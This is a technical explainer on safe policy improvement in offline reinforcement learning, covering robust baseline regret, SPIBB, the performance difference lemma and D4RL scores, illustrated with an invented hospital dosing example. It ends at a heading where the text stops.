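# Safe policy improvement over a reference policy: adversarial actor-critic training and improvement beyond the data's support

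## The problem: learning from records without doing worse than before

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An organisation uses a decision rule and has a log of past decisions and their results. It wants to compute a better rule from the log alone, with a guarantee that the new rule will perform no worse than the current one.

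The guarantee matters most where nobody can experiment freely. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms try decisions that seem useful and observe the effects. This is harmless in a simulator but can have serious consequences for patients. Accurate simulators of patients are hard to build, so the log is often the only data available. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the ethical point that a hospital should deploy a new treatment policy only when it is confident that the policy is no worse than existing ones.

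Never changing the rule is perfectly safe in this sense, but it improves nothing. A method must therefore also be judged by how much improvement its guarantee allows, and by whether that improvement can come from actions that are not in the log.

Suppose a hospital ward treats a serious infection (the numbers are invented). On admission, a doctor either treats the patient at once or waits a day for a laboratory result. A patient who waited then gets a low, middle or high dose. The written protocol prescribes waiting, then the low dose, but doctors do not always follow it. Of the 600 patients in the log, doctors treated 120 at once. Of the 480 who waited, 400 got the low dose and 80 got the middle dose; doctors have never given the high dose.

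### Basic definitions

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. On the ward, a state is a patient's condition on a given day, an action is a treatment, and the reward is a recovery score. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from earlier days that still affects what happens next.

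A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The protocol is a policy that waits at admission with probability 1. The return is the sum of rewards along one course of events, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a recovery score of 6 that arrives after a day's wait counts as 5.4. J(π) is the expected return of a policy π, and a better policy is one with a higher J.

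The value function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. If patients on the middle dose reach an average score of 6 and no further decision follows, the Q-value of that dose is 6. The value of state s, V^π(s), is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions π would take there.

The true Q is unknown, so algorithms estimate it. In an actor-critic method, the critic is the function that estimates how good actions are, and the actor is the policy being trained. If the critic's estimate is 6 for the middle dose and 5 for the low dose, training shifts the actor's probability towards the middle dose.

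A correct Q has to be consistent over time: the value of an action equals its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The Bellman error is the amount by which a critic f departs from this rule,

f(s, a) − ( R(s, a) + γ · E[f(s′, π)] ),

where R is the reward, s′ is the next state and f(s′, π) is the critic's average rating of the actions π would take there. Suppose a critic rates waiting at 7 and the day after at 6, and waiting earns no reward of its own. The Bellman error is then 7 − 0.9 × 6 = 1.6.

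Offline reinforcement learning is learning a policy from a fixed set of such records without trying anything new. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy, which here is what the ward's doctors actually did. Its support is the set of state-action pairs to which it gives a nonzero probability, and the high dose lies outside it. Coverage is the degree to which the data represent the states and actions that a particular policy would visit. Jiang and Xie measure it by the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. If a policy visits a pair 20 per cent of the time and the pair makes up 1 per cent of the data, the ratio is at least 20, and evaluating that policy takes on the order of twenty times as many records for the same accuracy. If the data don't contain the pair, the ratio is infinite.

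### Why taking the maximum fails

The obvious procedure is to fit a critic to the log and choose whatever action it rates highest. On the ward's second day, that might look like this:

| Dose on day two | Patients in the log | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 80 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 9 |

A neural network returns an estimate for every input, but there are no records of the high dose to correct its estimate there. The estimate could as easily have been 1, which would have done no harm, because maximisation passes over underestimated actions and builds the policy from overestimated ones. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the underlying mistake extrapolation error. They note that this error is not necessarily biased upwards by itself, but that combining it with a maximum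 creates an upward bias.

Having only a little data causes a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose all three doses were truly worth 5 and each estimate were off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest estimate would be 6 unless all three came out low, which happens one time in eight. The highest estimate would therefore average 5.75, even though each estimate is unbiased.

The error then spreads to earlier decisions through bootstrapping, which means training a critic towards targets that contain its own estimates. In Q-learning, for example, the target for an action is its reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. For waiting at admission, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Treating at once has a true value of 6, and the critic's estimate is accurate because 120 patients are on record. Since 8.1 is more than 6, the new policy makes every patient wait and then gives the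 high dose. Its true return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the protocol.

The log held ample evidence about both actions at admission. The 480 patients who waited had an average discounted result of 4.65, which contradicts the estimate of 8.1, but Q-learning never uses those complete outcomes. An error about a dose that nobody gave therefore reversed the choice at admission.

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for how the critic's errors spread. After each round of training, the critic's total error at an action is at most that round's new Bellman error plus γ times the previous round's largest total error among the actions available next. If every round adds an error of size b, the bound grows towards b/(1 − γ), which is 100b when γ = 0.99, a common choice.

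In ordinary, online reinforcement learning, an agent that overestimates an action tends to correct the mistake, because it tries the action, gets a worse result than predicted, and lowers its estimate. An agent learning from a fixed log cannot try the action, so it cannot correct its estimate this way.

This failure occurs in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic algorithm on recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, without letting it act. In one experiment, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same stream of data, but only one of them had generated the data by its own actions. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Training on a million steps from an expert did not help. The agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found the same problem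 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. With expert data, the learned policy earned negative returns while the critic's estimates were very large and positive. Adding data did not close the gap, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) again traces overestimation to the gap between the learned policy and the behaviour policy, and proposes choosing less uncertain actions when updating the critic. Other remedies use critics that favour low value estimates, or keep the reference policy wherever data are scarce.

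### The formal guarantee

The reference policy is the policy that the learned one must not fall below; some papers call it the baseline. A method achieves safe policy improvement if

Pr[ J(learned) ≥ J(reference) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the allowed loss and δ the allowed probability of failure. With ζ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the new policy's expected return would be at least 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This probability is over the random draw of the ward's log, so it does not mean that 95 per cent of patients do at least as well as before.

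The terms "safe" and "improvement" both overstate what this condition guarantees. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, observe that ζ is slack, so a method can satisfy the definition without improving anything. J is an average, so a policy can raise it while harming some patients more than the protocol did. The definition also assumes that the reference policy is acceptable. Galesloot and colleagues therefore add a separate mechanism for avoiding states marked as unsafe.

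Returning the reference policy unchanged satisfies the condition with ζ and δ both zero, so it is a natural fallback. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses it in a deployment rule that adopts a new policy only if the data certify that it beats the baseline. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate at which the method returned a policy worse than the baseline stayed at or below the 5 per cent target. The paper also reports how often the method returned a strictly better policy and how much value it gained. These measures are needed because a method that always returned the baseline would have an error rate of zero.

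Many papers, including *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and the work of Cheng and colleagues, take the behaviour policy as the reference. This is convenient because the log then contains direct evidence of how well the reference performs. But the reference can differ from the behaviour policy. On the ward, the protocol has an expected return of 4.5, while actual practice, with its departures from the protocol, averages 4.92 over the 600 patients. A learned policy with an expected return of 4.7 would satisfy a guarantee of doing no worse than the protocol and still leave patients worse off than they are now. The choice of reference therefore matters, and someone has to make it before any algorithm runs.

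### The performance difference lemma

Most of the later guarantees rest on one identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for any two policies. Call them "new" and "old". The advantage of an action under the old policy is Q^old(s, a) − V^old(s): how much better it is to take that action once, and then go back to the old policy, than to follow the old policy throughout. The lemma is

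J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E^new[ Q^old(s, a) − V^old(s) ],

where E^new is an average over the states and actions that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. In words, the gap between two policies is the discounted sum of the advantages that the new policy picks up along its way.

To prove this, we follow the new policy and add and subtract V^old of the current state at each step. After regrouping, the new policy's return equals V^old of the starting state plus a discounted sum of the terms reward + γ V^old(next state) − V^old(current state). Each term is, on average, an advantage.

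In the ward example, suppose the old policy is the protocol and the new policy waits at admission, then gives the middle dose on day two. Both policies do the same thing at admission, so the advantage there is zero. On day two, the middle dose is worth 6 and the protocol's choice is worth 5, an advantage of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. This equals the difference between the two policies' values at admission, 5.4 − 4.5 = 0.9.

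The two policies can also swap places, which gives

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · E^old[ V^new(s) − Q^new(s, a) ].

Cheng and colleagues use this form. If the old policy is the behaviour policy, the average is over states and actions in the log, but the formula requires estimating the values of the new policy, which nobody has yet followed. Kakade and Langford's form instead requires estimating which states the new policy would reach.

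When an imperfect critic f replaces the true values, the gap needs two corrections. In Jiang and Xie's generalised lemma, the true gap equals the gap according to the critic, minus the critic's Bellman error for the old policy averaged over the new policy's visits, plus the same error averaged over the old policy's visits, all multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). For example, using the estimates in the table, switching from the protocol to "wait, then high dose" gains 9 − 5 = 4 on day two according to the critic, or 3.6 after discounting. But the Bellman error at the high dose is 9 − 2 = 7, or 6.3 after discounting, and it is zero on the protocol's own path. The true difference is therefore 3.6 − 6.3 = −2.7, a loss. We can use the log to detect errors on the protocol's path, but it contains no data that would let us detect the 6.3.

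### Four senses of "beyond the data"

Claims that an offline method goes beyond its data can mean quite different things, and they need different assumptions.

The mildest kind of improvement is to beat the behaviour policy using only recorded actions. If the ward treated every patient immediately, its expected return would rise from 4.92 to 6, and 120 patients in the log support that choice. The new policy differs from the behaviour policy only in how often it takes each action. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many states and the outcome of each action is certain, a version of Q-learning restricted to recorded actions matches or beats the behaviour policy from any state in the data. Restricting a policy to recorded actions constrains it less than making it imitate their frequencies. As Kumar and colleagues remark, if the behaviour policy acts almost at random,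 a learned policy that must stay close to its probabilities will too, even when the data would suffice to learn a good one.

A policy can also join good parts of different recordings. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this stitching. From one recorded path from A to B and another from B to C, an agent can assemble a path from A to C that no recording contains. This works because of the Markov property, which means that what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Methods that ignore states and reweight whole recordings cannot exploit this property. If the behaviour policy picks between two actions by coin toss, a particular sequence of twenty actions appears about once in a million recordings, even though each action in it is common.

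The reference policy may itself take actions that are missing from the data. Suppose the hospital adopted a new protocol last month that prescribes the high dose for one group of patients, and the log ends before the change. A learned policy that copies the protocol for this group does no worse than the protocol there, however well or badly the high dose works, because the advantage of doing what the reference does is zero. The learned policy can therefore take these actions without an estimate of their value. It is harder to determine whether it can also improve on such a reference elsewhere.

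Finally, a policy may choose actions that appear in neither the log nor the reference policy, such as a dose halfway between low and middle. The case for such a policy depends entirely on an assumption about how values carry over from recorded actions to unrecorded ones. That assumption may be reasonable for a dose between two well-recorded doses, but the same kind of extrapolation gave the high dose in the table an estimated value of 9 when its true value was 2.

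### D4RL and its scores

Much of the experimental evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of recorded data that Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Each task pairs a fixed dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator in which researchers can run the finished policy and measure its true return. Most tasks involve simulated robots, including walking and running machines, a four-legged "ant" in a maze, a robotic hand, and a robot arm in a kitchen. Others involve traffic and driving. One of the kitchen datasets contains no complete performance of the task, so a policy can succeed only by combining pieces of the recorded attempts.

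For the running robots, the dataset names describe the behaviour policy. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" holds everything recorded during training up to the medium policy's level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts.

Scores are on a common scale:

score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return).

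*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, lists HalfCheetah reference returns of −280.18 for random play and 12,135 for the expert. A return of 5,000 therefore scores 42.5. A negative return, such as Kumar and colleagues observed with expert data, would score below 2.3.

The expert varies by task. For the running robots, it is a policy trained with a standard online algorithm. For some mazes and the traffic tasks, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. For driving and the kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score. A policy can score above 100 wherever it is possible to outperform the chosen expert.

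The scale has no reference point for the behaviour policy. A score of 60 is a large improvement if the data came from a policy that scores 40, but a failure of safe policy improvement if the data came from one that scores 90. In the first results that Fu and colleagues published, the algorithms of the time generally outperformed the behaviour policy on the running robots when the data were mediocre, and could match it when the data came from an expert. Except on Hopper, they did about as well with the medium-expert mixture as with medium data alone, even though half of the mixture was expert data.

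## Robust baseline regret: comparing two policies in the same possible world

A safety guarantee has to hold before anyone runs the new policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, base theirs on an estimated model of the environment. Their method considers every version of the environment consistent with the data and looks for a policy that does at least as well as the reference policy in each one.

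### The set of possible worlds

The model estimates the transition probabilities, which are how likely each next state is after each action in each state. The rewards are assumed known. For every state s and action a, the method also needs a bound e(s, a) on the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities. If a patient's estimated chance of recovery is 50 per cent and the true chance is 40 per cent, the chance of not recovering is also off by 10 points, so the sum is 0.2. The largest possible sum is 2.

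Counting records gives one such bound:

e(s, a) = √( (2/N) · ln( |S| · |A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where N is the number of records of that action in that state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability that any of the bounds fails. Suppose the ward's model has ten patient conditions and five actions, with δ = 0.05, and all the day-two patients were in the same condition. The 400 records of the low dose then give a bound of 0.26, and the 80 records of the middle dose give 0.59. With fewer than seven records the formula exceeds 2, which rules nothing out. For the high dose, any outcome remains possible.

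A possible world is any set of transition probabilities that respects all these bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true world is one of them. Writing J_w(π) for the expected return of policy π in world w, the method solves

maximise over π: min over w of [ J_w(π) − J_w(reference) ].

Regret here means the shortfall against the reference policy, so maximising the worst-case gain is the same as minimising the worst-case regret. Both returns in the bracket come from the same world. The safety proof takes two lines:

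J_true(learned) − J_true(reference) ≥ min over w of [ J_w(learned) − J_w(reference) ]

≥ min over w of [ J_w(reference) − J_w(reference) ] = 0.

The first line holds because the true world is in the set. The second holds because the learned policy has the best worst-case gain of all candidates, and the reference policy is one of them. The allowed loss ζ in the earlier definition of safe policy improvement is therefore zero.

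### The older test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) work without a model. They use a fifth of the recorded trajectories (complete courses of events) to pick one candidate policy, then test it once on the rest. The split matters because testing two policies on the same data, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, can raise the total risk to 10 per cent.

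The test uses importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate policy, divided by their probability under the policy that took them. If a trajectory has two actions and the candidate is twice as likely as the original policy to take each, the trajectory's return is multiplied by four. The algorithm uses the weighted returns to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. It adopts the candidate if the bound reaches a level the user has set, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found".

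In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set this level to an estimate of the initial policy's performance, with δ = 0.05. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine must get out of a valley, the most cautious version of the test could improve the policy with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when cross-validation limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. When they ran the method repeatedly on growing data, it wrongly declared a policy safe in less than 0.6 per cent of cases on Mountain Car, and never on a small grid or a digital marketing task. However, the risk builds up over rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound for k rounds from 2δ to kδ, which is 50 per cent for ten rounds at δ = 0.05.

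The user's level has to come from somewhere. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, assumed that the reference policy's return was known, since a large log of its decisions would give an accurate estimate. Without that knowledge, a cautious test has to allow for the highest return the reference might have:

min over w of J_w(new) ≥ max over w of J_w(reference).

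Petrik and colleagues present the earlier approach in this cautious form, although the test that Thomas and colleagues ran used the estimate. The cautious form is flawed because it can evaluate the two policies in different possible worlds, which cannot both be real. If the uncertainty is large, even the reference policy fails the test when compared with itself.

In one of their examples, the reference earns 0 at the first decision, where the consequences are known, and an alternative policy earns 1. Both policies then take the same action, which brings +10 in one world and −10 in the other. The alternative is better by exactly 1 in both worlds, but the older test rejects it because it compares the alternative's worst case of −9 with the reference's best case of +10. In general, with a sure gain of g and a shared uncertainty of ±M, the test accepts the alternative only when g is at least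 2M, so a large enough M can make it reject any gain.

### Why the best policy may be random

Example 4 of the same paper has two possible worlds. The reference policy's first action leads to a further choice in world 1, where the policy picks the worse branch and earns 2. In world 2, the same action earns 1. One alternative policy starts with the same action but picks the better branch in world 1 and earns 3. Another takes a different first action, which earns 2 in both worlds.

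| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Gain in world 1 | Gain in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Better branch | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-half mixture | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither alternative guarantees a gain by itself. If a policy takes the better-branch route with probability p and the sure 2 otherwise, it gains p in world 1 and 1 − p in world 2. The smaller of these gains is largest at p = 1/2, so the solution is the half-half mixture, which guarantees a gain of 1/2. This mixture fails the older test because its worst case of 1.5 is below the reference's best case of 2.

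When the transition probabilities are known, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so algorithms can ignore randomized ones. In this example, ignoring them would give up the whole guaranteed gain. Petrik and colleagues conclude that no constant factor bounds the loss from using only deterministic policies. In NIPS's published reviews of *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), a referee asked why they measured the loss as a ratio. The question is fair, because the loss in this example is only 1/2 when measured as a difference.

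Mixing helps because the two alternatives do well in different worlds. It doesn't help with a single yes-or-no decision whose effect might be harmful. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) applies the same criterion to one-off treatment decisions where hidden factors may have influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The data then give only an interval for the treatment's effect. The best rule keeps the reference policy's decision wherever that interval contains zero. Treating half of those patients would halve the possible harm, but it would not guarantee a gain.

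### How much improvement the guarantee allows

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best policy in the true world:

J(optimal) − J(learned) ≤ min{ 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · (ē_optimal + ē_reference), J(optimal) − J(reference) }.

R_max is the largest absolute value of a single reward. ē_optimal is the error bound averaged over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, and ē_reference is the same average for the reference policy. The last expression is the reference policy's shortfall, which appears because the learned policy is never worse than the reference.

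In practice, the last expression often determines the guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor multiplying the errors is 180. Average errors of 0.1 for each policy give a bound of 36, but no two policies can differ in return by more than 20 in this problem. By the counting formula, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 in the ward's ten-condition model would require about 3.6 million records of each relevant action in each relevant state.

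The bound is still better than the one for trusting the estimated model outright, which depends on the largest error anywhere. On the ward that error is 2, because nobody gave the high dose. In the bound for robust regret, the high dose matters only if the optimal or the reference policy uses it. But the older approach has the same bound when it maximises worst-case return and then applies its test. The proof treats the errors of the two policies separately, as the older test does, so the bound doesn't reflect the benefit of comparing them in one world.

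Under this objective, the learned policy can still safely copy the reference's unrecorded actions. But a new use of the high dose has to beat the reference even if the dose leads to the worst outcome in the model, and new uses will rarely meet that requirement. ARMOR, a later method, optimizes the same objective with neural networks.

### Why the exact solution is hard to compute

Finding the worst possible world for one policy is easy. The error bounds are independent of each other, so an algorithm can work backwards from later states and choose the worst permitted probabilities for each action separately. Comparing two policies is harder because the algorithm has to find the world where the new policy does worst relative to the reference. When both policies take the same uncertain action in a state, the same probabilities apply to both, so the worst choice depends on how often each policy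 reaches that state and what it does afterwards.

Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard, even when the new policy is fixed and only the worst world must be found. An efficient general method could therefore also be used to efficiently solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

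Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the 2016 proof relied on a restrictive constraint on the policies, and they prove hardness without it. In their construction, each possible world sets a separate copy of a variable for each of its occurrences in the formula. One policy earns 1 if every clause of the formula has a true part. The other picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all its copies agree. The gap between their returns can reach 2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise it is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of variables. Computing the largest gap would therefore decide satisfiability. The problem remains hard even when the bounds are independent and no state recurs.

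If an uncertain action can recur, checking only the extreme worlds is not enough either. In another example by Engelen and colleagues, an unknown probability x lies between 0 and 1, and the gap between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is zero at both ends and largest near x = 0.54.

Some cases are easier. If the transition probabilities of all the reference policy's actions are known exactly, its return is the same in every possible world. Maximising the worst-case gain then means maximising the worst-case return, which standard algorithms do in polynomial time. Engelen and colleagues show that comparing two given policies is also efficient whenever they share no uncertain action. The worst world for one policy and the best world for the other can then be combined into a single world, so the older test, which compares one policy's worst case with the other's best case, is exact.

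### The approximate algorithm and its results

Petrik and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm that sets the error bound to zero for every action the reference policy would take, whether or not the estimate is accurate, and solves the resulting easier problem. Their reasons are that the data often come from the reference policy, so its transitions are well estimated, and that errors often affect both policies alike and cancel out.

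The shortcut loses the guarantee. In another invented case, the protocol prescribes a certain drug in intensive care but hardly ever calls for moving anyone there. Doctors often transferred patients anyway, and nearly always used other drugs. The three patients who got the protocol's drug all recovered, so the model predicts that everyone on it will recover. The algorithm treats this prediction as exact, and may send many more patients to intensive care to receive the drug. Several NIPS referees noted the missing guarantee, and one asked whether the result could be arbitrarily worse than the exact solution.

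In the first experiment, a grid of 12 columns and 3 rows represented customers using a website. The columns were stages of the interaction, the rows were factors such as satisfaction, and the reference policy ignored the rows. The data came from random actions, so the reference policy's actions were not overrepresented. The paper reports the average change in return over 40 runs, with up to 3,000 samples. When samples were few, treating the estimated model as accurate could produce a policy much worse than the reference. The approximate algorithm was reliably safe, and its advantage over the other methods, including the older approach, was greatest when data were scarce.

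The second experiment concerned buying and selling energy with a battery. The model had 1,000 state-action pairs, but only the movements between ten price levels were uncertain. The reference policy came from a simplified version with three price levels. Averaged over five runs, the approximate algorithm did best in most cases, but the entire plot covers only −0.20 to +0.15 per cent. The shortcut of setting the error to zero for the reference's actions also fits this problem poorly. Prices move independently of what the battery's owner does, so they cannot be certain after the reference's action and uncertain after any other. The shortcut therefore acts here as a penalty for departing from the reference.

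Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, left the approximate algorithm out of their comparison. They object that it assumes the model has no error in the reference policy's transitions. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, as theirs did, the algorithm therefore treats the whole model as exact. This objection is weaker against the original proposal, which was for deterministic reference policies. They also found that the algorithm required too much computation to check its safety on anything but simple tasks; their procedure repeated each experiment 100,000 times.

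They also object that restoring the guarantee requires a conservative safety test, which consistently failed in their experiments. The data were so sparse that the largest error bound was always 2, and a method that returns the reference policy whenever the test fails would never have changed the policy. Their alternative, SPIBB, drops the search for a worst world and keeps the reference policy's probabilities for any action with too few records.

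## SPIBB: keeping the reference policy where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues named their algorithm SPIBB, for Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the reference policy, not training a critic on its own estimates. The algorithm takes a log, the reference policy and a threshold N∧, and works as follows:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state, and estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log.
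2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records as rare.
3. Give each rare action exactly the probability that the reference policy gives it.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Then recompute the values for the new policy, and repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

SPIBB finds the policy with the highest return in the estimated model among all policies that copy the reference on rare state-action pairs. This takes about as long as ordinary planning in that model and avoids the NP-hard search for a worst world.

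Laroche and colleagues illustrate one improvement step with a state that has four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Reference policy | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | rare | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | rare | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB keeps the reference policy's probabilities for actions 1 and 4. The remaining probability, 0.7, goes to action 3, the better of the two well-recorded actions. Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but there are too few records to trust that estimate, so its probability cannot rise. The average estimated value in this state rises from 2.6 under the reference policy to 3.0. Ordinary planning would always choose action 4, for an estimated value of 4.

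SPIBB gives any action missing from the log the same probability as the reference policy does. If the reference never takes that action, neither does SPIBB, so on the ward it could never prescribe the high dose. SPIBB improves on the reference only by moving probability between well-recorded actions, and therefore cannot exploit a good action that the data lack.

### The looser variant

The last column of the table shows a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It assigns probability to actions in order, from the highest estimate to the lowest. Each rare action gets at most its reference probability, and the first well-recorded action gets all the remaining probability. In the example, action 4 gets 0.2 and action 3 gets 0.8, which drops action 1 and raises the average estimate to 3.2.

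This variant has no safety guarantee. A few unlucky records can make a good action look bad, and the variant would then stop using it. Even so, it was safer than the original in most of the experiments and usually achieved higher returns. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the behaviour policy's tendency to choose better-than-average actions, so the actions it seldom takes are often poor. When they collected the data with a random policy instead, the original performed slightly better.

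### What the theorem guarantees

An earlier result by Petrik and colleagues implies a number of records at which no fallback is necessary. If every state-action pair has at least

N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ )

records, then with probability at least 1 − δ the best policy in the estimated model is within ζ of the truly best policy. It is then also at most ζ below the reference. V_max is the largest absolute value that a return can have.

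For a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so the formula requires about 8.2 million records of each state-action pair. With 100 pairs, the total is about 820 million records, even if the data cover every pair equally. About two thirds of the logarithm comes from the term 2^|S|, which allows for the possibility that any action leads to any state.

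SPIBB's theorem removes the condition that every pair must reach the threshold. Writing Ĵ for the expected return in the estimated model, the allowed loss is

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ Ĵ(learned) − Ĵ(reference) ].

The proof turns SPIBB's problem into one without rare actions. It combines a well-recorded action with any rare actions the reference policy takes afterwards, up to the next free choice, and treats the sequence as a single action. If the reference policy produced the log, the log contains at least N∧ examples of each such sequence. The estimated return of any policy that SPIBB may choose is then close to its true return. The reference is one of these policies, so its estimated return is also close to its true return, and the bounds on the two errors add up to the first term of the formula.

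The second term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. If it exceeds the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement.

Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the first term is twice as large as it needs to be. As the theorem stands, if we ignore the predicted gain, SPIBB needs four times as many records as the earlier formula for the same ζ, or 32.8 million for each state-action pair whose probability it can change.

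### Choosing the threshold

A threshold of zero turns SPIBB into ordinary planning, and an infinite one returns the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy on the ward is what the doctors actually did, which has an expected return of 4.92. Treating at once has 120 records and a value of 6. With any threshold up to 120, SPIBB treats everyone at once, for an expected return of 6. With a threshold of 121, treating at once counts as rare, as does the middle dose with its 80 records, so SPIBB changes nothing and the return stays at 4.92.

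Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments, far below what the theory requires. In the 25-state problem, N∧ = 10 makes the first term of the guarantee about 181, but the expected returns of two policies can differ by at most 2 when returns lie between −1 and 1. The term falls below 2 only when the threshold reaches around 82,000 records. At practical thresholds, the theorem therefore guarantees nothing, and the evidence that SPIBB is safe comes from experiments.

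### Tests on small problems

A method can do well on average and still occasionally produce a terrible policy. To detect this, Laroche and colleagues generated a new data set in each of their 100,000 repetitions, trained every method on it and computed the true return of the resulting policies. They report the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1 per cent.

The first problem was a grid of 25 cells with a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. A move went in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time, sideways 20 per cent, and backwards 5 per cent. The reference policy earned 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6.

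Ordinary planning in the estimated model beat the reference on average but often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even with very large data sets. The reference took some actions so rarely that even a large data set might contain them only once or twice. If such an action happened to turn out well, the model assigned that outcome a probability of 1.

Maximising the worst-case return did worse still, producing policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were most plentiful, and ignored the goal. High-confidence policy improvement, the importance-sampling test, was nearly safe but fell well short of the optimum. The data required for importance sampling also grow exponentially with task length, whereas SPIBB's allowed loss grows linearly with the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) if V_max is fixed.

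The strongest competing method was RaMDP, also from Petrik and colleagues, which subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward of an action with N records. It tied with the looser SPIBB variant for the best mean, and the original SPIBB was close behind. But in its worst 1 per cent of runs on small data sets, RaMDP fell below the reference, while the looser variant stayed above it. RaMDP was also hard to tune, because it worked well at κ = 0.003 but behaved like ordinary planning at 0.002, and at 0.004 the goal no longer influenced its policy. Laroche and colleagues could find the right value because they could measure true returns, which someone with only a log cannot do. Choosing N∧ is difficult for the same reason, although SPIBB worked over a wider range of values.

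The proof requires the reference policy to have produced the data. In experiments with data from a random policy instead, both versions of SPIBB still clearly outperformed their rivals, but neither was completely safe when N∧ was 10 or less and there were at most 20 trajectories.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, and reference policies of varying quality. When the reference was a tenth of the way from random play to the optimum, ordinary planning and RaMDP had the best average performance and safety, because almost any change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious with this reference unless the data set was large. When the reference was nine tenths of the way to the optimum, only the two SPIBB versions counted as safe in the worst 1 per cent of runs.

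A policy described as "safe" could still perform somewhat worse than the reference. Laroche and colleagues call a loss of half the gap between the reference and the optimum a good result, since it leaves the policy 85 per cent of the way from random play to the optimum. They also say that the theorem predicts such a loss, but at N∧ = 10 the theorem would allow a loss of any size.

### SPIBB with a neural network

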